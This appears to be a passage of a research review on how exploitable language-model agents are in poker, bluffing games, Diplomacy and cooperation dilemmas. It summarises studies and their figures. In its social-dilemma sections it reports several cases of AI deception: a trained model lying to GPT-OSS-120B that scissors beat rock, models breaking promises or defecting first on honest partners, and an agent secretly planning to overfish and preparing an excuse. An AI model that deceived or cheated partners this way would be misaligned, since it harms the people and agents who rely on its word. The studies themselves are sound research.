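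GPT-4o's loss to CFR+ implies that its exploitability is at least 0.08 chips a game, but the margin of error easily includes zero. As with Timbers and colleagues' Leduc agent, the true figure could be several times higher. Dai and colleagues conclude that large models can exploit players who aren't at equilibrium, but a model could win such a match just by making fewer mistakes than its opponent. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested, so the totals are mainly of historical interest.

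### What goes wrong in the reasoning

Dai and colleagues also read the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and found three recurring flaws. The models relied on rules of thumb where a professional would work out the odds and the hands the opponent might hold. They also got facts wrong. GPT-4o, for example, judged a king and a ten to be a weak hand and preferred to fold, although a calculator gives the hand about a 60 percent chance of winning. Finally, some actions contradicted the models' own reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B, holding a three and a ten, correctly argued for folding and then raised.

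GPT-4.1-mini scored 20 samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2, where 2 is professional standard, to measure how common the flaws were. In Leduc, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.53 for avoiding rules of thumb, 0.18 for getting the facts right and 1.53 for acting on its own reasoning. The scores for o4-mini were 1.80, 1.56 and 1.85. Even the weakest model's actions mostly followed its reasoning, and its bigger problem was reasoning from false premises.

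Models that reasoned better did not reliably win more chips, either. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.98 for avoiding rules of thumb. It still won an average of 14 chips per opponent in Leduc, while o4-mini lost an average of 2.6, though that gap is small enough to be luck.

### Newer models against a stronger solver

The most recent large test against a solver comes from GTO Wizard, which offers poker study tools. Its program works out a strategy for no-limit hold'em during play instead of storing one in advance. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

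*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models without tools, each over 5,000 hands against this program. The table gives results for some of them in big blinds per 100 hands. The margins are 95 percent intervals, calculated from the standard deviation listed for each match.

| Player | Result after removing luck | Raw result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 6.0 | −26.3 |
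| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 7.3 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 | −53.2 |
| Always folds | −64.6 ± 3.4 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | −173.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead in chips against a superhuman solver, but their leads disappear after correcting for luck. The correction works because the solver's strategy is known. GPT-5.4 was 29.1 ahead in raw chips. Averaging over every hand the solver might have held, instead of using only the one it held, reduces that to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and another 13.8 for the solver's random choices that happened to favour the model leaves −17.8. The method favours neither side on average, and it gives the same precision as ten times as many uncorrected hands.

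The top three models are too close to rank, but they are clearly better than GPT-4, which did far worse than a player who always folds. Provost and colleagues put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 at less than three years. Misread cards account for part of the remaining weakness. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its starting hands, for example by treating the ace of hearts and six of spades as suited. GPT-4 made much stranger errors, once reading a board of 2, 6, 5, 5 and 5 as five fives.

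All 14 models date from March 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. GTO Wizard states on its undated *AI Poker Leaderboard* that it has tested every major language model and that none has won.

### Why a small loss can hide a large weakness

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses money even to a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that an equilibrium player sometimes takes but the model takes too often or too rarely. Always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors is purely a frequency mistake, so it doesn't lose on average against an equilibrium player. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes.

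Slumbot gives some idea of how much this could matter. It lost to GTO Wizard's program at about the same rate as GPT-5.3 did. But Lisý and Bowling's local best response won more than 300 per 100 hands from its 2016 version. GPT-5.3's loss shows that its exploitability is at least about 16 per 100 hands and gives no hint of the maximum. (The same caution applies to GTO Wizard's program. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero, but the results they give for it are match results.)

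GPT-5.3 appears to make many frequency mistakes. When the solver opened with a raise, the model re-raised only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An opponent who knew this could fold to the re-raises, losing little, and play more aggressively after a call. The models also tended to consider only the hand they held, not how their bets would look across all the hands they might have held. Provost and colleagues infer that the models are "likely highly exploitable".

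That inference is plausible but untested, and it is weakened by the prompt, which told the models that they were facing a solver trying to approximate a Nash equilibrium. A player who believes that its opponent won't adapt has little reason to disguise its hand, so predictable play is partly a sensible response to the prompt. The same model might mix its actions more if the prompt warned it that the opponent was tracking its play, though Foster's matching-pennies results suggest that it would still mix badly.

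### Chess and other board games

Chess doesn't require mixing, because both players see the whole board and an optimal player can make the same move every time without giving anything away. Early language models still did worse in games of this kind than in games like poker. *GTBENCH*, a 2024 set of ten games by Duan, Zhang and colleagues, tested models of the GPT-4 generation against a simple tree search that ran 1,000 simulations per move. The models lost every match in four games without chance or hidden information, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but were competitive in games with chance or hidden information, such as three-card Kuhn poker.

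This probably has as much to do with the games as with the models. In a board game, a search program can check the consequences of each move directly, and one oversight may lose the game. Luck and hidden cards in poker let a weaker player win some of the time.

More recent chess rankings come from Game Arena, Google DeepMind and Kaggle's platform for matches between models. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings, well above the previous Gemini generation. The rankings are based on over a hundred matches between every pair of models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Both the chess rankings and Game Arena's 900,000 poker hands compare language models with one another, so a model can rank first in chess even if a conventional chess engine would beat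 it easily.

Consistency is also an exploitable weakness in chess. If a model always answered the same moves in the same way, an opponent who beat it once could keep winning by repeating that game. In practice, random sampling and the provider's changes to the model make this harder.

### Liar's Poker, a rough side-by-side test

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to comparing the two kinds of agent in the same game. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent called Solly to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Each player receives three digits, each 1, 2 or 3. Players take turns bidding that the hands together contain at least a certain number of some digit, such as four 2s. Each bid must be higher than the last, and a player can challenge instead of bidding. If every opponent challenges, the bidder either keeps the bid or raises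 it, which is allowed only once. The bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the final bid is true and loses 1 unit to each if it is false.

Solly learned through self-play over billions of hands, using the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash. To measure how exploitable it was, Dewey and colleagues froze copies of it at different stages of training and trained new opponents against each. In the three-player game, where a player can win at most 2 units a round, an opponent won about 1.0 unit a round against two copies of a barely trained Solly, but only about 0.25 against later versions. The seat made no real difference, and giving the opponent a larger network did not improve its results.

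Self-play therefore made Solly much harder, but not impossible, to exploit. The 0.25 figure is a lower bound, and with three players there is no equilibrium guarantee to compare it with.

In the two-player game, which is zero-sum in the ordinary sense, Solly also played language models. The table gives each opponent's winnings from Solly per 100 hands.

| Opponent | Hands | Opponent's winnings (± standard error) |
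|---|---|---|
| Opponent trained to beat Solly | 1,000 | +12 ± 3 |
| Experienced human players | 100 | +4 ± 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | −9 ± 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | −19 ± 3 |

An opponent trained to beat Solly won 12 units per 100 hands from it. Solly won 19 from GPT-4.1 without training against it. This suggests that GPT-4.1 is more exploitable than Solly, because an opponent trained against GPT-4.1 would presumably win even more. But the evidence is thin, since the difference between 12 and 19 could be due to chance and a stronger exploiter might win much more from Solly. o3's loss of 9 is too small to support even a tentative ranking.

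Both language models bid according to the odds given their own digits, took other players' bids at face value and generally didn't allow for bluffing. GPT-4.1 never replaced a challenged bid. The models' bids reflected their hands so closely that an attentive opponent could have inferred one from the other. In a three-player trial with Solly and two copies of o3, one copy's bids leaked information that helped the other copy, which won 15 units per 100 rounds. Solly lost 3 and the first copy lost 12. Dewey and colleagues think that adaptable humans would easily beat these models, but they didn't test this.

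Later models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also lost to Solly when they played without help. Each match lasted only 200 rounds, so the standard error is about 7 units per 100 rounds. The finding that they all lost is more reliable than the size of any one loss.

Training an opponent against a language model would have completed the comparison, but nobody in this study did so. Cost is one likely obstacle. Solly's exploiters trained for a million steps each, which takes little compute when the target is a small network. In the GTO Wizard matches, GPT-5.4 cost about 38 cents a hand, so training on 100,000 hands would cost around $38,000. The test is affordable for many models, though. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost of about 1.4 cents a hand, the same training would cost roughly $1,400.

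### Training a language model on good play

Developers can try to remove these weaknesses by training a model on the game. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples that combined CFR+'s moves with professional-style explanations, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the solver's regrets. Its loss to CFR+ over 100 games of Leduc fell from 68.5 chips to 34. It scored 1.93 for avoiding rules of thumb, above o4-mini, but only 1.06 for factual accuracy, which suggests that it learned the style of professional reasoning faster than it learned to work out the odds.

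*SpinGPT* (Maugin and Cazenave, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional in fast three-player tournaments, and then on 270,000 hands from a solver. The final model matched the solver's action in 78 percent of test decisions, counting bets within half a big blind of the solver's as matches.

An earlier version, trained only on Maugin's play, beat Slumbot by 13.4 (± 12.9) big blinds per 100 hands, but only after Maugin and Cazenave replaced each all-in with a smaller bet. Maugin's tournaments began with 25 big blinds per player, where going all-in is often correct, while Slumbot's matches begin with 200. Before the change, the model kept going all-in and lost heavily. An opponent who knew about this habit could have waited for a strong hand and called. The change fixed only the flaw that the match had made obvious, and an opponent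 searching for others might have found them.

The final model beat the earlier version by 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands with 25-blind stacks, but Maugin and Cazenave didn't play it against Slumbot. Agreement with a solver is also an imperfect measure of exploitability. At equilibrium, a player often mixes between actions that are worth exactly the same, such as calling and raising with a certain hand. *SpinGPT*'s training marked only the highest-valued action as correct. A model that learned this perfectly would make the same choice every time in the same situation, and opponents could learn to predict it.

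### Reasoning about what the opponent expects

Another approach improves the model's strategy in rounds without changing the model. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, in games such as Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops between battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins. The model first suggests a strategy, called level 0. It then receives a prompt describing the opponent's likely play and suggests replies. The software simulates matches with these replies and builds the next level from the ones that do best.

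The results depended heavily on which earlier levels each new level responded to. In the simplest version, each level responded only to the one before it. In Colonel Blotto, this produced a three-step cycle like rock, paper, scissors, in which each level beat the last and sometimes lost to the one before that. This version won more against the unaided model than any other, but its exploitability was 1, meaning that the right opponent would beat it every time. When each level instead responded to an even mix of all the earlier ones, exploitability fell to 0.22. In a third version, each level responded to an equilibrium calculated among the strategies found so far, and exploitability was 0.27.

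These aren't dramatic improvements on the starting point. Kempinski and colleagues describe the unaided model's exploitability as low, but they plot it without stating a number. The model spread its choices almost evenly over all 45 possible troop divisions, and near-random play is hard to exploit in this game. It still favoured some hopeless divisions, including two that put every troop on one battlefield and could never win. The simplest version therefore improved the model's match results but made it more vulnerable to a worst-case opponent.

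It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the language model. The software runs the simulations and calculates the equilibria, while the model proposes candidate strategies. Kempinski and colleagues prove that a version of the third method reaches a Nash equilibrium as long as the model has some chance of proposing every strategy. Random guessing would also meet that condition, although good suggestions could lead to an equilibrium sooner.

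### Letting a solver decide

After their fine-tuned model still lost to CFR+, Dai and colleagues gave it a solver. Their system, ToolPoker, trains Qwen2.5-7B to query a single tool while reasoning. The tool returns the solver's action and supporting figures, such as the chance of winning and the opponent's likely hands. Training rewards the model for using the tool properly and for choosing the solver's action. ToolPoker lost 3 chips to CFR+ over 100 games of Leduc and 5 to DeepCFR at limit hold'em. Dai and colleagues attribute these losses to occasional errors in calling the tool, although losses this small could also be luck.

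Since tools count as part of the player, the combined system might come close to being strategy-proof in Leduc. How close depends on how often the model fails to pass on the solver's decision. Suppose that the solver plays a perfect equilibrium, and that the model departs from it in at most a share q of games, whatever the opponent does. In this version of Leduc, a game can end anywhere from a win of 14 chips to a loss of 14, so a departure costs at most 28. The system's exploitability is then at most

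28 × q

chips a game. If q is 1 percent, that is 0.28 chips, which is more than nine times what ToolPoker lost per game to CFR+.

The condition "whatever the opponent does" is hard to meet. If the tool call tends to fail after some unusual sequence of bets, it might fail in only 1 percent of ordinary games, but an opponent could produce that sequence on purpose and make it fail far more often. The opponents in Dai and colleagues' matches were not trying to do this. The tool also has to draw its action at random from the solver's mixed strategy, because always returning the most likely action would make a sound strategy predictable.

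The protection comes entirely from the solver. The language model queries the solver and copies its answer, which a short script would do more reliably. ToolPoker's explanations score close to professional level and may help someone learning poker, but the decisions they explain are the solver's.

Dewey and colleagues also gave the model more freedom by showing it the probabilities that Solly would use at each decision in Liar's Poker and letting it choose how to use them. Most models did better with this advice, and some finished ahead of Solly. GPT-5.4 also used only about 930 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per decision, down from 4,050. Dewey and colleagues see the wins as evidence that the models' own reasoning added something, since copying Solly would only break even, but small wins over 200 rounds could also be luck. A model that can overrule the advice to try to win more can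 also overrule it by mistake, so whatever protection Solly's policy offers no longer carries over to the combined player.

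## Are language-model agents exploited when cooperation is possible?

An agent can play safe in poker without giving anything up, but in a social dilemma, an agent that never risks cooperating misses the gains from working together. Language models often take that risk, and some keep cooperating after their partner has stopped. A small model has learned through training to exploit this behavior in a much larger one. More recent models usually stop cooperating with a partner that openly defects, though some are slow to stop.

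### A game about trust

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of each round, the players privately receive different hands (rock, paper or scissors). The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. A player holding rock can't tell how much its coins are worth to it until it knows whether the other player holds paper or scissors.

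Each player then sends one message, which may be true or false. Next, both players simultaneously propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals total ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, they share the coins in proportion to their proposals. Both players then see the hands and proposals, so a player who discovers a lie can respond to it in the next round.

If both players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five. Five coins are worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each player averages 27.5 a round as the hands change. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets all ten coins, worth 100 in total, and each player averages 50 a round.

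The security value of Trust-and-Split, the highest average a player can guarantee itself, is 27.5 a round. A player can guarantee this by always asking for ten coins, which gets it at least five whatever its opponent does. It can't guarantee more, because the opponent may also ask for ten every time.

### Training an opponent against a frozen model

Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to maximize its reward against GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger open-weight model from OpenAI that they kept fixed at its low reasoning setting. Qwen2.5-7B did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their rewards then widened. The results are averages over three training runs.

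Some of the small model's success came from a crude lie. For example, when GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the small model held scissors, the small model would claim that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the exchange that Piche and colleagues reproduce, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not consider that the other player might be deceiving it. The researchers did not test a higher reasoning setting, which might have helped.

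The same pattern appeared with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, which the trained opponent began to exploit after about 150 steps. This result is more tentative because it comes from a single training run. Further runs were not done because queries to the model were slow and cost about $300.

Unlike the poker matches, these experiments show an opponent taking value from a language model after training against it, but they do not show how a current frontier model would fare. They also add less variety than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues' automated search exploited the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in bargaining.

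### Ordinary training makes models greedy

One possible defence against exploitation is to train language models on social dilemmas. Piche and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play against copies of themselves, with each player learning from its own reward. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions, Trust-and-Split, and a game without messages in which players divide hats, books and balls whose values both can see.

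During training, every model family became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first earned more than constant defectors would, then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. Language models pick up cooperative habits from human text, but these habits did not last through this kind of training. Small networks that learn the prisoner's dilemma from scratch also tend to end up always defecting.

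The training counts rewards from later rounds, so generosity would earn an agent more against a partner that already returned favours. But if the partner doesn't yet return them, the agent earns more by asking for more coins. The training also doesn't account for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns.

Rewarding each player for the combined earnings of both has the opposite effect. Agents trained this way earned 49.9 a round with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. The cooperators could have guaranteed themselves 10 more than they got. Even an agent that asked for nothing with a losing hand and ten coins with a winning one would have averaged at least 25. The trained cooperators must therefore have given away coins in some rounds when the coins were worth more to them than to their opponents.

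### How Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that would cooperate with cooperators and stop cooperating with everyone else. They adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm first designed for small neural networks. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions to influence what a learning opponent learns.

Reinforcement learning gives each move a weight. A positive weight makes the move more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less likely. In ordinary training, the weight is the move's advantage, which here is how much more the agent earned from that round onwards than it did in other games with the same sequence of hands. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

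weight in round t = A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S(t),

where S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) × A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k < t.

A₁ is the agent's own advantage and A₂ is its partner's. S(t) measures how well the earlier rounds went for the agent, and γ, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose a generous proposal lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, while a greedy proposal does the reverse. The table shows the resulting weights with β = 1 and γ ignored.

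| Proposal | Earlier rounds went well (S = 2) | Earlier rounds went badly (S = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Generous (A₁ = −1, A₂ = 3) | −1 + 3 × 2 = 5 | −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7 |
| Greedy (A₁ = 1, A₂ = −3) | 1 − 3 × 2 = −5 | 1 − 3 × (−2) = 7 |

The agent learns to be generous after its partner has treated it well and greedy after being treated badly. Without the added term, the weights would be −1 for generosity and 1 for greed regardless of what had happened before, and the agent would drift towards greed. When Piche and colleagues removed the term by setting β to zero and changed nothing else, the agents became greedy in every training run. A very high β also causes problems, because an agent can then increase the added term by doing badly itself.

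The agents played half of their training games against older versions of themselves, which kept their opponents varied. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the trained agent plays using only what it observes.

### How the trained agents fared

The table shows how much each type of agent earned per round in Trust-and-Split. All three types are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are averages over eight training runs.

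| Agent | Against greedy agents | Against cooperators | Against Advantage Alignment agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Against greedy agents, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, only 1.3 less than they could have guaranteed themselves. When paired with each other, they earned 41.6, more than the 27.5 that two greedy agents earn. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. In the game with hats, books and balls, Advantage Alignment agents again lost slightly to constant defectors, by 82.0 to 86.5. Unconditional cooperators lost to the defectors by 68.3 to 141.7.

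Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new opponents against them, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. These opponents failed to exploit the agents and instead learned to cooperate, because the agents punished greed and rewarded generosity. A more capable opponent might still exploit them, for example by taking everything in the last round.

Asking for reciprocity in the prompt was less effective. An untrained model prompted to play tit-for-tat did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not achieve robust cooperation in the other two games.

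The training method is unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play, and the table's averages include them. If those two runs earned 27.5 a round both with themselves and against greedy agents, the other six averaged about 46 with themselves and 25.8 against greedy agents. The successful runs therefore cooperated better than the table's averages indicate, and were slightly easier to exploit.

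The method also failed when Piche and colleagues tried it on a model from another family, Olmo 3 7B, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Settings chosen for Olmo might have worked better. The researchers offer no worst-case guarantee, so the evidence for robustness is limited to the opponents they tested, all in two-player games.

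### An earlier warning from Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) found that language models cooperated well but were poor at defending themselves. The paper changed the rules of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate in private and fight over territories called supply centres. In the standard game, the first player to hold 18 centres wins. In Welfare Diplomacy, a player scores points each year equal to its centres minus its military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Everyone can score well by disarming, but a player without units can't defend its centres.

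Agents built on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did well when playing with copies of themselves, mostly by disarming together. Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one or two players with exploiters. Each exploiter first played like the GPT-4 agent. Once three years had passed, or the other players had ten or fewer units in total, it switched to a policy trained by reinforcement learning on standard Diplomacy and began seizing centres. When it held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it returned to the GPT-4 policy, disarmed and collected points.

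A single exploiter profited at the other players' expense. The language models failed to defend obvious targets and kept disarming while their neighbours attacked. Mukobi and colleagues describe the models as "extremely dovish and credulous" because the models continued to attribute peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks began.

The size of the weakness is uncertain because the researchers played only one game with each set of exploiters. They also measured what the exploiters gained, not what the victims lost. The exploiters followed a fixed script and did not train against the language models, so a purpose-built opponent might have gained more. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to act as exploiters, but this worked much less well than the reinforcement-learning policy.

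Later models are less trustworthy partners, at least in the standard game, where only one player can win. In a preliminary analysis, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that models broke between 35 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 percent (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures don't show that the later models are harder to exploit, because a model that breaks promises may still miss other players' lies.

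### Newer models against defectors

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested three newer models on contracts between a caterer and a customer. Over 11 weeks, the customer pays in some weeks and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers food in others. Nobody enforces the contract. Each model performed 180 contracts against a scripted exploiter that never paid or delivered, and 180 against a conditional partner that kept its promises until the model broke one.

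The table shows each model's average profit as the supplier. The last row shows the scripted conditional partner's result in the same role.

| Supplier | Profit from a customer who never pays | Profit from a conditional partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −11.4 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −19.6 | 53.9 |
| Scripted conditional partner | 0.0 | 49.0 |

All three models limited their losses against an exploiter, though Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react. The customer has to pay first, so a supplier can see that a payment is missing before it spends anything on ingredients. As the supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped cooperating as soon as the customer broke the contract, while Opus 5 still kept its side in about 10 percent of its turns after the breach. As the customer, Opus 5 ended up about 16 worse off against the exploiter than the scripted conditional partner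 would have been, and the other two models did about as well as the script.

The same models often cheated honest partners. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 percent of its games with the conditional partner, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. The prompt told the models only to maximise their own utility. When Sajja and Zimmermann told them not to defect first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the models defected much less often.

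The prompt may also explain why some models give too much. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, everyone risks losing what they have kept. When five scripted partners contribute nothing, the sixth player can't reach 120 alone, so its best response is to contribute nothing too.

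None of the five models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, played that best response. An agent that contributes an equal share of the target in this situation gives up 20 of its 40 units without gaining anything. Its partners don't gain either, so this is waste rather than exploitation in the usual sense. The prompt included a statement that the group "must" reach the target, but no instruction for the models to maximise their own payoff. In a separate test with no risk of loss, most models contributed less when Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own final payoff mattered.

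Small open-weight models differ in how they respond to betrayal. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous opponents and extortionate ones, which cooperate just often enough to exploit a cooperative partner. Llama 3.1 8B was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after a round in which both players had cooperated. Two of the three reasoning models retaliated clearly but often ended up in mutual defection, which left both sides with low scores.

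Reminding a reasoning model that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score widened the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate opponents from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same reminder did not help an ordinary instruction-following model.

A generous model can also lose without meeting a deliberate exploiter, because some models cooperate far more than others. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compares models in a game where each agent decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In groups made up of a single model, the cooperation rate was 100 percent for Claude, 16 percent for Grok and 0 percent for Qwen.

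*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five that announced their plans before acting. Some models treated the announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, even though every agent saw the full results of each round.

One bad actor can also harm a whole group without beating any particular member. In a fishing game in *Social Priors* (2026), four agents could sustain a shared fishery on their own, but no group kept it going for the full 12 months when an agent trained to be antisocial joined them. In one run, the antisocial agent agreed to a 10-ton limit, then privately planned to catch 12 tons and prepared an excuse.

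Piche and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen model, but none of these 2026 studies did. A scripted opponent that always defects is easy to recognise, so a model that handles it well may still lose to an opponent that has learned when and how to cheat.

### Is generosity a weakness?

The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split look perfect when measured against the security value, as always-defect does in the prisoner's dilemma. Against greedy opponents, Advantage Alignment agents fall slightly short of that value, and cooperators fall short by 10.

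The ranking changes if the baseline is the best payoff that any of the three agents achieved against the same opponent. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy agent earns 30.0, which is 11.6 less than the 41.6 another Advantage Alignment agent would have earned. The cooperator's largest shortfall is 10.0, against greedy agents. The Advantage Alignment agent's largest is 5.7, against cooperators, because it takes less from them than a greedy agent would.

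The choice between greed and reciprocity then depends on whom the agent expects to meet. Suppose that a share p of its opponents are Advantage Alignment agents and the rest are greedy. Choosing Advantage Alignment over greed gains 11.6 with the first group and loses 1.3 with the second, so it pays off when

11.6p > 1.3(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 10 percent. This is a rough figure because results varied between training runs. Unconditional cooperators make greed more attractive. If the population consists only of cooperators and Advantage Alignment agents, a greedy newcomer earns more than an Advantage Alignment newcomer would when more than about two-thirds are cooperators. It earns more than a cooperative newcomer would only when the share is above about nine-tenths.

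Unconditional generosity hurts the generous agent and also rewards others for exploiting it. Language models can recognise an opportunity to exploit an opponent. In one example from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model's tendency to defect rose sharply once its reasoning had identified an opponent that always cooperated.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared one-shot and repeated dilemmas by having six models play each other in four games. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what everyone earns if all cooperate. In one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o averaged −0.13, and the other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14, partly because they gained from defecting when GPT-4o cooperated.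 In this setting, cooperating was a mistake for an agent trying to maximise its own payoff.

When the same two players faced each other repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, the six models earned an average payoff of 0.59. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. The average payoff rose to 0.99, so selecting for individual success favoured cooperation. The models mostly justified cooperating as a way to increase their own payoff, so their cooperation did not depend on kindness. The result covers only these six models, none of which was built to exploit the others.

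Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying whichever model earned more, and this did not always favour cooperators. When the whole population was a single group of six, the model that contributed least prevailed, because everyone in a group faces the same risk and whoever contributes less keeps more. In a larger population that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high.

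Mukobi and colleagues treat the ability to punish defectors as part of cooperating well. In a simplified version of Welfare Diplomacy, they proved that players can disarm early in equilibrium, and that everyone does better the earlier they all disarm. The equilibrium holds only because the other players would join together to seize the territory of anyone who broke the peace. The GPT-4 agents disarmed but did not punish attackers, so a single exploiter could profit.

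An agent can sustain cooperation without losing much to a greedy opponent. In Trust-and-Split, an agent that offered cooperation in the first round and then matched a greedy opponent for the other nine would score only about 2.5 points less over the whole game than if it had been greedy throughout. The Advantage Alignment agents lost about 13 points, so they conceded more than they needed to. Claude Opus 5 gained nothing by delivering food to a customer who had already failed to pay, and GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing by accepting that scissors beat rock. Developers could remove losses like these without making an agent less cooperative towards honest partners.

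## Can an opponent steer an agent that is still learning?

Attackers beat KataGo and GPT-OSS-120B by practising against copies that never changed. An agent that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, but its opponent then has some control over what it learns.

Suppose a learner repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, against an opponent that starts with tit-for-tat. Steady cooperation earns the learner 3 a round and steady defection about 1, so it gradually learns to cooperate. The opponent then switches to constant defection and earns 5 a round until the learner stops cooperating. Each update was sensible because it moved the learner towards whatever had earned more so far. But the opponent chose its early moves to influence those updates. It gave up the extra 2 points it could have gained by defecting when the learner first cooperated, and earned far more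 later.

### A benchmark for manipulation

An opponent can do well against a learner without manipulating it, so theorists use the Stackelberg value as a benchmark for what the opponent could earn honestly. This is the most the opponent could earn by committing openly to one policy while the learner best responds. This value is never less than the opponent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often more, as when Bully commits to daring in Chicken.

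Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out when an opponent can beat this benchmark. The answer depends on which kind of regret the learner keeps low. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, is

max over b of Σ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ and bₜ are the actions of the opponent and the learner in round t, u is the learner's payoff, and b is a single action that replaces all of the learner's choices. Swap regret is

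max over s of Σ [u(aₜ, s(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where s can replace each action with a different one, such as Right wherever the learner played Left, and Middle wherever it played Right. A no-regret learner's average external regret shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does, and a no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret does the same. Low swap regret guarantees low external regret, but not the reverse.

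Against any no-regret learner, the opponent can secure roughly its Stackelberg value per round by playing its committed policy, slightly adjusted to break ties, every time. The learner then faces an opponent that never changes, and it eventually best responds. (The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.)

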